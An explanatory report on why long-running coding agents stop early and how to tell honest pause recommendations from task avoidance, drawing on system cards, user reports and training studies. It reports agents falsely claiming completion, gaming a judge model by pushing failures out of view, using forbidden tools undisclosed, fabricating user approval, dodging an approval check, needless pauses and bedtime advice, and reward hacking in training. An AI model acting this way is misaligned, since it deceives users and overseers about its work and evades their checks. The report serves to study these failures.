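# Telling honest recommendations to pause from task avoidance in long-running coding agents

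## Why coding agents stop and what makes a stop honest

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it or something else ends the run. Developers give these agents jobs that would take a programmer days, such as moving a codebase from one library to another, so runs have grown long. According to *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's developer guide to the model, it completes runs lasting several days. Hardly anyone watches all of such a run. The user comes back to a final message, in which the agent sometimes reports that part of the work remains and recommends a pause.

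A coding agent's recommendation to pause can be good advice. The agent may have reached a decision that only the user can make, or the rest of the job may go better in a new session. But the message may read the same when it comes from a habit the model learned in training, of wrapping up at about that point, even though the agent could have carried on and the user wanted it to.

### How a run ends

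The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages the memory and determines when a run is over. At each step it sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with text, tool calls (requests to do things like read a file or run a command), or both. The harness carries out the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

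GitHub documents the same rule for its Copilot agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for OpenAI's Codex and adds that the last message often answers the request but may be a question to the user. The rule includes no check of the work, so an agent that has finished, an agent with a question, and an agent that writes "next I'll update the tests" without making the call all end their runs the same way. Anthropic's harness labels such a result a success, which its documentation explains as Claude having finished the task normally, but the only evidence for this is a reply without a tool call.

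Other endings come from outside the model. A developer can cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, though Anthropic's harness sets neither cap by default. A service can fail mid-run, a reply can hit its length limit, and a safety classifier can block a request. These endings leave status codes, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* covers several of them. It also describes runs that end because Claude returns an empty reply of two or three tokens straight after a tool result. This can look like quitting, but a common cause is a message format in which the harness inserts user text after every tool result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn.

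In some products, a run no longer ends when the model sends a final message. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* covers the goal modes of Codex and Claude Code, in which the agent keeps cycling through planning, acting and testing until it meets a condition the user has set.

### What length does to a run

Everything the model reads or writes during a run, including file contents and command output, is added to the conversation. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how long that conversation can get. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models have windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and others have 200,000. Bolin notes that a single turn in Codex can involve hundreds of tool calls, which may be enough to exhaust the window.

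Long runs get into trouble before then. A model's accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect that developers call context rot. As the window fills, the harness may also compact the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary so the run can continue. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) gives an example from a codebase with dozens of files to convert. At the start, the developer had told Claude which code style to use, how to wrap the old interfaces, and that it should keep the original function signatures. After the compaction, Claude kept converting files correctly for a while but went wrong in the final batch, which the developer attributed to the agent forgetting its instructions.

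So advice to start a new session can be sound. A developer writing at slhck.info came to prefer a new session with a written handoff because, after compaction, he or she couldn't clearly see which assumptions had survived. A handoff document restates the goal, the work done and the next steps, and a person can read and correct it before the next session begins. The complaint about compaction partly applies to Codex, because according to Bolin its compacted history includes an encrypted item that the user cannot inspect.

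An agent that cites its context limit often doesn't know how many tokens it has left. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Claude models that automatically receive a running count. Other models have to estimate unless the developer or the harness supplies a figure, and supplying one can itself prompt the agent to cut its work short. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions Fable 5 occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand off, or trims its own work, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic had already warned developers that earlier models sometimes wrapped up as they neared the limit, and suggested telling the model that compaction was automatic.

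### Where habits of stopping can come from

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a test suite, another model or a person, scores the attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely, including things nobody asked for. If the tests cover only part of a job, an agent that skips the rest scores as well as one that does it all, and if training also penalizes length, the agent that skips scores better. The agent's explanation for stopping may not affect the score, or may raise it merely by sounding reasonable. A model could therefore learn when to stop more or less separately from how to explain stopping, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why the agent actually stopped.

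### Three questions about a stop

An honest recommendation to pause cites true facts, serves the user better than carrying on would, and states the agent's actual reason for stopping.

The facts are usually the easiest part to check, because they can be compared with files and logs. Whether the stop benefits the user depends on what the user wanted and what would have happened otherwise. As a rough test, the stated reason caused the stop if the agent would have kept going without it. The test is only rough because two causes may each have been enough. Suppose an agent says it stopped because its context window was nearly full. If it would have stopped at the same place with the window half empty, it gave the wrong reason, even if the window was in fact nearly full.

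A stop can help the user even when the agent's stated reason for it is false. Imagine an agent that stops just before running a database migration and writes that the test server is down. The server is up, and the agent never tried to reach it. But the migration script has a bug that would have deleted customer records, so the stop happens to protect the user. A scoring method based only on outcomes would reward this stop despite the made-up explanation.

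An agent can report true facts and stop at a good time, yet still give the wrong reason for stopping. Suppose it pauses because a token countdown is low, but writes only that the tests pass and the code is tidy. Both statements are correct, and the pause avoids a bad compaction. But the user doesn't learn about the countdown, so they don't know that removing it would let the next run go further.

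Suppose an agent runs a deployment command, gets "permission denied", concludes that its credentials have expired and stops to ask for new ones. The credentials are fine, but the agent used the wrong account, and the user loses an evening. This is a sincere mistake, because the error really was why the agent stopped, and it would have continued if the command had succeeded. The remedy is better diagnosis, and a penalty for dishonesty would target the wrong fault.

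An agent that falsely claims to have finished gives the user no recommendation to pause, and no reasons for one, to assess. For example, it writes that all twelve endpoints of a web service work and that the tests pass, when three endpoints return placeholder data and it never ran the tests. This may well be the most damaging case, because a user who reads "I suggest we stop here" at least knows that work remains.

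### What task avoidance is not

Task avoidance, or shirking, means stopping, deferring or trimming work because of a learned tendency, when the agent could do the work and the user wants it done. Both terms describe a pattern of behaviour and don't assume that the model dislikes the work, gets tired or intends to avoid it. Likewise, calling a stop "sincere" means only that the stated reason matches the cause.

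An agent that stops because it lacks the skill, a password or a working tool isn't avoiding the work. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 55 studies to sort the ways agent runs go wrong into 36 types, and lists "Stopping Too Early" separately from token limits, unavailable tools and ambiguous goals. In practice, inability is harder to distinguish from avoidance. An agent that has failed at something four times might manage it on the fifth attempt, so whether it "could do" the work depends on how many attempts the user would have paid for.

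A coding agent should sometimes stop and ask the user for input. The suggested instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* allow a stop for a significant change of scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user has to make, or an irreversible or destructive action. Anthropic's suggested wording for Fable 5 is nearly the same. Neither company counts session length as a reason to stop. The instructions in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* explicitly rule it out and let the user decide whether to scale down the task.

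Requests of this kind are common. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers took 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and had Claude classify why it had stopped:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
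| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The categories describe what each stop was for, but not whether the user needed it. A choice between approaches might be a significant design decision that needed the user's input, or a routine one that the agent could have made itself. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

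Needless questions can also come from excess caution, which hurts the user about as much as avoidance does. Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, writes that OpenAI's model takes boundaries seriously and may stop where the user would happily let it continue. Strongly worded rules about asking first, written to restrain earlier models, can make this worse. Caution and avoidance differ in what triggers the stop. A cautious agent should halt before deleting a table but make thirty routine edits without stopping. If the agent is avoiding work, its stops should depend on the amount of work done or remaining, even when every remaining step is safe. Overcorrecting is also risky. Anthropic describes a balance in which an agent that pauses at every possible question loses most of its usefulness and one that always pushes through risks misreading what the user wanted.

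Refusal depends on the content of a request, so a model that declines to write malware will decline a ten-line request as readily as a long one. Developers test for needless refusals separately, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. That result has no bearing on whether the model would finish a long migration.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, as when a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills so that its developers will think it harmless. Because it serves an aim, it should vary with the consequences the model expects from its score. Task avoidance can be a leftover from training that serves no aim. One transcript may not be enough to tell the two apart, since in both cases the model fails to do work it could have done.

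### The 40-module migration

In another invented case, a user asks an agent to migrate 40 modules of a codebase to a new database library. The agent migrates 26 and stops, writing that this is "a good stopping point" and that the rest needs a fresh session.

The remark about a fresh session is a factual claim about what the agent could still do in the current one. "A good stopping point" is closer to a judgement, and its truth depends on the state of the code and on what the user is waiting for. Either might be correct without having caused the stop. To judge it, one would have to know:

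- what ended the run, and whether the harness had shown the agent a turn limit or a token countdown;
- whether the 26 finished modules work, and whether the agent tested them or only reported that it had;
- what the other 14 are like: more of the same, harder cases left for last, or something that needs a decision from the user;
- whether the codebase runs at all with some modules on the old library and some on the new;
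- how full the context window was, whether the harness could compact it, and whether an earlier compaction had already lost anything;
- what the user had asked for, which might be all 40 by morning or as many as the agent could manage;
- how the remaining 14 would have turned out if the agent had carried on, compared with a new session working from a handoff;
- whether the agent would have stopped at module 26, with the same explanation, if the window had been nearly empty.

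## Reports of early exits, deferred work and false claims of completion

Most of the published evidence that coding agents quit early concerns Claude. Some comes from users' accounts of their own sessions, and the rest from the system cards Anthropic publishes with each new model. The cards include feedback from pilot users, who try a model before its release, and excerpts from real sessions inside the company. Claude's prominence may only reflect how much Anthropic publishes. OpenAI's users also seem to encounter needless pauses, judging by Provencher's remarks on GPT-6 Astra.

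### Stopping before the task is done

The most detailed account comes from an AI safety researcher who gave Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two older Claude models, large jobs to do unattended. The researcher told the agents exactly when they could stop. The agents checked those conditions, found that they hadn't met them, and stopped anyway, giving excuses that made no sense or plainly contradicted the instructions. This tended to happen after a stretch with little progress, even though the agents would have made more if pushed to continue. Because they had just checked the conditions, they can't simply have misjudged how much work was left.

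Early stopping happened most on big, difficult tasks that the researcher handed over whole, and was somewhat more common when the task was vague. It also happened when the agent only had to improve a number it could easily measure. Opus 4.5 often stopped right before its context window ran out. Opus 4.6, with a window of a million tokens, did this less, but it often stopped well before compaction.

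Some of this behavior could be unreliability. A long run gives an agent many chances to decide that it has finished, and one wrong decision ends the run, while continuing for too long is hard to notice. The researcher doubts that this explains most of the behavior, because the early exits continued under explicit instructions to be thorough and the opposite fault, unreasonable thoroughness, never appeared. The researcher instead suspects training, including penalties on length.

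When several agents worked on one project, a false claim that it was finished could also spread between them. One agent would write in the shared notes that the whole project was complete and in great shape when only its own part was. Later agents read this and often continued to accept it despite contrary evidence.

No transcripts or counts support this account, and it reflects one person's tasks and instructions. It is useful mainly because it describes specifically what the agents knew when they stopped.

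The complaints about Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, are much weaker evidence. *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit*, an unsigned and undated web article, repeats them without linking to the original posts. Users of Claude Code describe an agent that interrupts a long job to ask "should we stop here?" or to show a multiple-choice question that includes the option "pause here, I'll continue later". They say it does this at random points rather than between stages of the work. The article says a full context window isn't the cause, but gives no figures for how full any user's window was.

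The article takes "I'll continue later" as a sign that the model would prefer not to go on. That seems doubtful, since the phrase is an answer for the user to pick, and the "I" may well be the user. The article also suggests, more plausibly, that Anthropic may have trained the model too strongly to confirm before taking significant actions, in which case these stops would be excess caution rather than avoidance. Telling the agent at the start to finish the whole task without asking reportedly reduced the interruptions but didn't end them.

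Pilot users of the next model, Opus 4.8, had a similar complaint. Anthropic's *System Card* (28 May 2026) lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from its staff and outside testers, who said the model often paused to ask unnecessary follow-up questions. This is better evidence than the web article because the developer heard from the users directly and had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. However, Anthropic gives no numbers and warns that some of the feedback doesn't match its measurements of related behaviour.

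The same card also reports behavior closer to dishonest pausing. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. According to its review, one pattern prominent internally was that Opus 4.8 stopped early and framed this "as a principled limitation". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but printed no example of the pattern, so the evidence is one model's summary of what employees had written about another.

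In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a single model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports complaints of laziness and "context anxiety", including cases where the model stopped complex tasks for unclear reasons. In one such case, a user asked Mythos 5 to take its time and search a knowledge base exhaustively for papers for a survey. The model made one tool call, said there were no relevant papers, and ended the search, although a counter it could see showed 2.43 million tokens remaining.

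### Advice to rest

In the spring of 2026, many users noticed that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit describing such messages, some of them months old. Claude had given one user the advice three times in a night. Another said that Claude often gave it at around 8:30 in the morning and promised to pick things up again "in the morning". Some users found the messages thoughtful and others annoying.

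The article is about Claude in general, not coding agents in particular. But two weeks later, Anthropic listed the habit under early stopping in the Opus 4.8 card, calling it a "strange recurring issue" in interactive sessions where the model was working as an agent.

Nobody has established the cause. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behavior "a bit of a character tic" on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. The outside experts Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed suggested phrases picked up from training text, hidden instructions from the developer, or a tendency to say goodnight as the context window fills up, but they had not tested these ideas.

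Advice to rest usually fails the test of true facts, even when it happens to be right. An agent that tells a user it is late and they need sleep usually doesn't know the user's local time or how tired they are. If the user is exhausted at midnight, the advice is correct only by luck, because the model would have written the same thing in the morning. The agent has better grounds if the user has mentioned the hour or said that they can't concentrate. A coding agent can also look up the time with a single command, though the machine it runs on may be in another time zone.

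For a long coding job, the advice wouldn't justify a stop even if the facts were right. A tired user can go to bed while the agent keeps working, and many people start long runs so that the work can continue while they sleep. The user's tiredness is a reason for the agent to pause only if the next step needs the user's attention, such as a design decision or approval for something risky. In that case the agent should name the step.

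### Leaving part of the work out

An agent can also finish a smaller job than the one it was given. Anthropic describes one case among the problems it flagged by hand in about 5,600 sessions with Opus 4.8. A user wanted the Claude app to show which language was selected for dictation. The agent built this for the main chat but skipped the Claude Code screens, on the grounds that they had no language setting. When the user asked why, the agent read the code and found that dictation there did use a language.

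The agent said in its summary that it had left out those screens, and it offered to reconsider. But the reason it gave was a false assumption that it could have checked in minutes. When questioned, it also said it had wanted to limit the change to the part of the code the request pointed to. The user got an incomplete feature and a false explanation for it, but it is hard to tell whether the agent was avoiding work or made an honest mistake about the app.

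Outside pilot users made a similar complaint about the next model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026), they noticed it doing less than they had asked, either by investigating too little or by not fully carrying out their instructions. The company's own tests found that the model disclosed bad or lazy behaviour substantially more readily, which at least tells users that work is missing.

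Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) contains a weaker sign of a model cutting work short. In one internal test, models had to find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers had already solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, and Anthropic suggests this may have been because Mythos 5.1 ran somewhat shorter investigations on the same token budget.

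### Claiming that the work is done

Two long sessions with Opus 4.8 show how a false claim of completion can arise. In one, a user at Anthropic asked the agent to monitor the automated tests on several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and fix any failures until the changes were ready to merge. The agent delegated the monitoring to subagents, separate copies of the model that it could start for smaller jobs, and told the user that it was "babysitting" the tests.

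Often nothing was watching, because the subagents exited after a single exchange even when they had reported that they were checking in the background. Several times the user found failures that the agent should have caught. When the user complained, the agent explained that the subagents quit silently and admitted that its memory files already contained a note about this. In its next update, it said that it was babysitting again. Later it discovered that it had missed failures because it had been reading the wrong source of test results. More than a thousand turns after that, the user asked whether it was really babysitting, and it answered that it wasn't. The scheduled check had lapsed when the conversation turned to something else, but the agent had kept writing "running" in its summaries.

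The harness explains why the subagents stopped, but not why the agent kept reporting that they were working when it could have checked. Avoidance doesn't explain the reports very well either, because the agent was busy throughout and fixed some of the failures. It may have copied a status line from one summary to the next without checking on the subagents. That would still be a false claim, but the remedy would be to have the harness fill in the status line rather than to train the model to work longer.

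In the other session, which lasted three days, the user wanted to test a change to a billing system. The agent was to run a scan and then confirm that the amounts in the billing log added up. It twice named the billing log line as the thing to capture. Expired credentials, server errors and broken builds made it hard to get the scan to run. When the scan finally went through, the agent wrote "Done" without having looked at the billing log, reported the scan's status and findings, and asked whether the user needed anything else.

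Everything the agent said about the scan may have been true, but it mistook the hardest step for the whole task. Anthropic describes this as losing track of the goal. Context rot or a compaction might cause that in such a long session, although Anthropic mentions neither. The user caught the error at once because they knew what the scan was for, but someone skimming the message the next morning might have missed it.

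The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff and had Claude look for clear problems, including mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped them by type:

| Problem | Cases among 886 uses |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
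| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 |
| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 |

In one of the 16 cases, the user asked the agent to rebuild a revenue report. The agent ran several checks that didn't involve producing the report, then told the user it had verified the work "end-to-end". The user ran the report and it failed immediately.

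Sixteen in 886 is a little under 2%, and the true rate could well be higher. A model reading a transcript can only spot a false claim if something in the transcript reveals it, as the user's error message did here. If nobody had run the report, the claim might have passed as true. The figure also covers everyday use of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to jobs that last for days, where there is more to finish and more to lose track of. None of the five groups covers early stopping, although pilot users of the same model complained about it. Anthropic chose which groups to illustrate, so it may have found others.

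Anthropic's controlled tests give a more favourable picture. In a test of whether models report honestly on their own coding work, Opus 4.8 gave dishonest reports about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview and a seventeenth as often as the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Opus 4.8 was the model that kept falsely claiming to watch the pull requests. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models in simulated scenarios, but staff who used it for real work found that it still exaggerated how complete its work was. These results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated scenarios include few very long tasks and few with several agents, which are the conditions in which the false claims about watching pull requests occurred.

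Delegation makes false claims easier in another way, because the agent may pass on what a subagent told it as if it had checked for itself. In another Opus 4.8 session, the user asked which model had produced a dataset. A subagent couldn't determine this and gave an answer that it said was a guess. The agent gave this answer, which was wrong, to the user as a fact it had verified. The model that reviewed the draft of the Opus 5 card raised the same issue, and Anthropic says it plans to test for this.

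In one case, a harness used a judge model to prevent early exits. Whenever Opus 4.8 tried to finish, the judge read the most recent 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent the agent back to work if it found failing tests. Opus 4.8 read the script behind this check and decided that some of the failing tests were irrelevant to the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and tried to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the portion the judge read. It may have been right about the tests, but it did extra work to get past the check when it could have told the user that it disagreed. Anthropic describes attempts to get around a judge model as very rare.

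### Agents that carried on

Other users have the opposite complaint, sometimes about the same models. A developer of weather-forecasting software asked Opus 4.6 for a script and mentioned planning to run it on another machine, but the agent started preparing to run it itself. Another time, the developer signed off with a message about being busy, and the agent took this as permission to carry out a plan it had just proposed. A colleague's agent found that a software library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, changed it and pushed the change to the main branch without asking. The developer admits that the first two messages could have been clearer. Even so, it is hard to describe Opus 4.6 as simply prone to stopping early.

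Anthropic found clearer violations when monitoring its own use. Opus 4.8 sometimes kept retrying requests after a server signalled it to slow down, despite instructions not to retry, because it reasoned that obeying would waste work. A near-final version of Opus 5 was instructed to tell the user if it couldn't open a web page with the approved tools. Instead, it opened the page with a forbidden tool and, Anthropic notes, didn't disclose this. Mythos 5 once made up a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change.

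Anthropic reports inventions of this last kind, where they could affect security, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. (A completion is a single output from the model, not a finished task.) Working around a block was much more common, with nine cases in the 886 everyday uses, but the two figures use different units and standards of seriousness. In one of the nine, a change needed approval from two people because an agent had written it. The agent tried to relabel the change as the user's own work so that one approval would be enough. After a permission check blocked this, the agent left the step to the user.

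An agent can carry on too long without breaking any rules. Outside testers complained that Opus 5 did too little, but Anthropic's staff saw it recheck answers, especially at higher effort settings. Its training transcripts also showed that it often added things to coding tasks that nobody had asked for. The two groups may have given it different kinds of work. An agent might also do too much and too little within one task, by checking the easy part five times and leaving out the hard part, and someone who counts only hours or tokens would miss that.

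### Ruling out causes outside the model

Many kinds of interruption look like quitting to the user. Someone who returns to an idle agent and a half-finished migration should first check the end of the log, which usually shows whether the model ended the run. The model ended it if the last entry is a reply without a tool call, but something else stopped the work if the last entry is a tool call with no result.

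A run may end early because it hit a usage limit, either a cap on the run itself or the account's daily allowance. The work then tends to stop mid-step, with a status code and no closing message.

A permission prompt is easier to miss because the run hasn't ended. The agent has asked to do something, and the harness is waiting for approval from a user who may be asleep. If the action was routine, the solution is to change the permission settings before the next run. The agent is at fault only if it had a safe way to do the same thing without approval, or could have worked on other parts of the job while it waited.

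Crashes include lost connections, laptops that go to sleep and server errors that outlast the harness's retries. Subagents need a separate check because one can crash while the main agent keeps running normally, as happened with the pull requests. An empty reply straight after a tool result may come from the message format described earlier. Correcting the format and rerunning the step tests this.

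It also helps to confirm which model was running, because a complaint about Fable 5 may concern a stop that an Opus model made. In Anthropic's apps, a request to Fable 5 that triggers certain safeguards goes to an Opus model instead, with a notice to the user. According to Anthropic, that model was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out. The second-hand reports about Opus 4.7 include none of these details. In those cases the questions about stopping at least came from the model, but nobody knows what text the harness had sent it beforehand.

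The literature search passes this check easily, because the model ended it with its own message and had more than two million tokens left. The billing session also passes, because the agent had got past the expired credentials and server errors before it wrote that it was done. In the pull request case, the log would show two separate faults. The subagents exited because of how the harness ran them, but the agent wrote the false updates itself, so fixing the harness would correct only the first fault.

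## How training could teach an agent to avoid work

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends an attempt, for instance when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps. A language model ends its own attempt by producing a token that closes its reply, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. Training can therefore change when a model stops, and if shorter runs score better for any reason, the model will tend to stop sooner.

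Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about how they reward their coding agents. Most of the evidence below comes from experiments on smaller models and from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has described two behaviors its model learned in training.

### Length penalties

A length penalty is a deduction from reward for each token, step or unit of time that the agent uses. Developers have good reasons to want one, because long runs cost money and reinforcement learning tends to make models wordier even where the extra words achieve nothing. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, tracked a model's answers to competition maths problems it could already solve reliably. As training went on, the answers grew longer, with more repeated phrases and words of hesitation, while accuracy hardly changed.

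A token penalty can teach an agent to stop too early if it weighs tokens more heavily against success than the user would. Suppose the reward is the chance of passing minus 0.03 for every 100,000 tokens. An agent has a 0.80 chance of passing if it stops now, and another 200,000 tokens would raise that to 0.84. Continuing adds 0.04 to the reward for passing but subtracts 0.06 for tokens, so training favours stopping. But if the user values success at 500 dollars and pays 3 dollars for those tokens, the better chance is worth 20 dollars to them, and they would gain 17 dollars if the agent continued.

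This penalty would be about right for a user who valued success at 50 dollars, because 0.06 of 50 dollars is 3 dollars. For the user in the example, it treats the tokens as if they cost 30 dollars. The AI safety researcher who reported early exits in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suspects this kind of mismatch. On the long jobs the researcher assigns, a grader would often have difficulty measuring the last improvements, but it can count the tokens exactly.

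Tasks that the agent will probably fail create a worse incentive. If every failed run scores zero before the penalty, a run that quits at once scores higher than one that does nine tenths of the work and then fails. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, avoids this by applying its penalty only to runs that succeed. That wouldn't fix the example above, though, because the expected penalty would be 0.84 × 0.06, or about 0.05, which is still more than the 0.04 the agent gains.

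Much depends on what the penalty counts. Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 with a penalty on a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If x is that total, the penalty is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the run gets longer. With k = 1 and q = 0.5 (again invented), a unit costs 0.71 when x is 1 and only 0.10 when x is 99. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy requests and keep thinking on hard ones. The coding agent in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) faces a penalty on long replies at each turn, which reaches its maximum once a reply exceeds 2,048 tokens. An agent could take hundreds of short turns and pay very little, so I would expect this penalty to produce terse replies more than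 early exits.

Putting a price on length can cost finished work. Wan and colleagues warn that controlling length on hard problems often lowers accuracy, because a line of reasoning that looks redundant may still lead to the answer. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained models to carry out tasks across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. In one version of the training, a turn's credit for eventual success shrank by 5% for every turn that followed it. The opening turn of a successful 20-turn run then earned 0.95^19, or about 0.38, against 0.23 in a 30-turn run. The researchers call this a "length tax", and removing it raised the share of tasks that the models completed:

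| Model size (parameters) | With the length tax | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

With the tax, the two smaller models' runs were 9% and 20% shorter than with a standard training method, and the lost successes were mostly on medium and hard tasks. Each figure averages three training runs that varied considerably, so the gap for the smallest model could be chance, though the other two gaps are less likely to be.

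The experiment didn't involve coding jobs that last for hours, and it didn't measure whether the models ignored instructions to continue or made up excuses. A penalty could indirectly teach a model to make excuses if training reinforced whatever closing message happened to accompany a well-timed stop, but this is conjecture.

### Training where a full window ends the run

Some harnesses compact the conversation when the context window fills up, and others end the run. A model trained in a harness that ends the run has a strong incentive to wrap up before the limit. If it keeps that habit in a harness that compacts, it will stop when it doesn't need to.

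Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) confirms part of this. As models became more capable, their training runs hit the context window limit more often. Anthropic therefore gave Haiku 4.5 precise information about how much of the window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and persist when the limit was further away. Together with other measures, this helped limit what the card calls agentic "laziness", meaning that a model stops too early, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners. The card includes no figures and doesn't separate the effect of this measure from the others. It does show that Anthropic has deliberately trained a model to wrap up based on how much context it has left, which may have something to do with why a token countdown makes Fable 5 cut its work short.

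The reward in *FrogNano* contains a similar incentive. A run that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, turns or time earns 0.5, while an ordinary success earns up to 1. Suppose an agent near the limit has a 45% chance of success if it wraps up now and an 80% chance if it works until the limit cuts it off. If we ignore the length penalty, wrapping up earns more on average (0.45) than continuing (0.40).

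Bad compaction during training might also teach an agent to avoid work. *T1* (2026), on training agents to work in a terminal, describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving the agents with a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. An agent would then benefit from finishing before the first compaction. A developer who saw only the growing turn count might add a length penalty, which would push the agents to stop sooner without restoring their memory.

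Composer 2 had the opposite incentive. It wrote its own summaries during training, and the final reward applied to the whole chain of work, including the summaries. If this theory is right, Composer 2 should be less inclined to stop before a compaction than a model trained without compaction, but Cursor's report doesn't include that comparison.

The theory fits Opus 4.5, which stopped right before its context window ran out, better than it fits Opus 4.6 or the literature search that Mythos 5 abandoned. The researcher suggests that Opus 4.6 may have carried over habits from training with shorter windows. If so, its stops should cluster around an older limit, such as 200,000 tokens, and it would be fairly easy to test this by counting where they fall.

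### Graders that check part of the task

An agent loses no reward by skipping work that the grader doesn't check. Someone who replied to the researcher's account said that graders commonly check only part of the work a training task requires, but had heard this second-hand.

Cursor's evidence is much better. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company trains Composer on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less, and the company changed the reward. Cursor had also been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely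 to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

In this case, a developer saw avoidance emerge during training and traced it to a specific flaw in the reward. The model's questions also looked considerate, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them. Cursor writes that Composer recognized it wouldn't be punished, but the explanation doesn't require that. Training strengthens behavior that escapes a penalty, whether or not the model understands why.

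Fully trained models also do less of a task when the check covers less of it. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a React data table in Angular, another framework for web interfaces. The agents had the working original to copy from and had to deliver a library that other programmers could reuse. The researchers scored the results with 222 browser tests of the table's behavior. They ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, half with Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5.

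In six runs, the agents did not know about the tests and were told to exit once they believed the work was complete and correct. They delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests, so each was missing at least 33 behaviours. All six had checked their work with their own unit tests, which ran pieces of code separately and did not cover most of the interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

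In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the 222 tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. One agent never ran them and scored 161. The other eleven scored 221 or 222, but seven of those agents had put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration app, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed when they switched off the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library, whereas the same change broke 12 of them for an Opus 4.7 library that its app did use. Several of the GPT-5.5 agents nevertheless reported delivering a complete library.

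No run hit a time or token limit, so in every case the agent itself decided that it had finished. But saving effort doesn't explain all of this, because where the library existed and the demonstration app ignored it, the agent had implemented the same functionality twice. The study compares prompts and tools, not training methods, and leaves open whether training on test results produced the behaviour. It also covers only 18 runs on one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

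### Guessing what the grader wants

An agent might do only the checked part of a job out of habit, or because it has some idea of how the grader will score it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) calls the second case reward seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

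Reward hacking means using a shortcut to score well without doing the job properly. It neither implies reward-seeking nor follows from it. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but the model may do it from habit without ever reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may do exactly what the user wants as long as it believes the grader rewards that.

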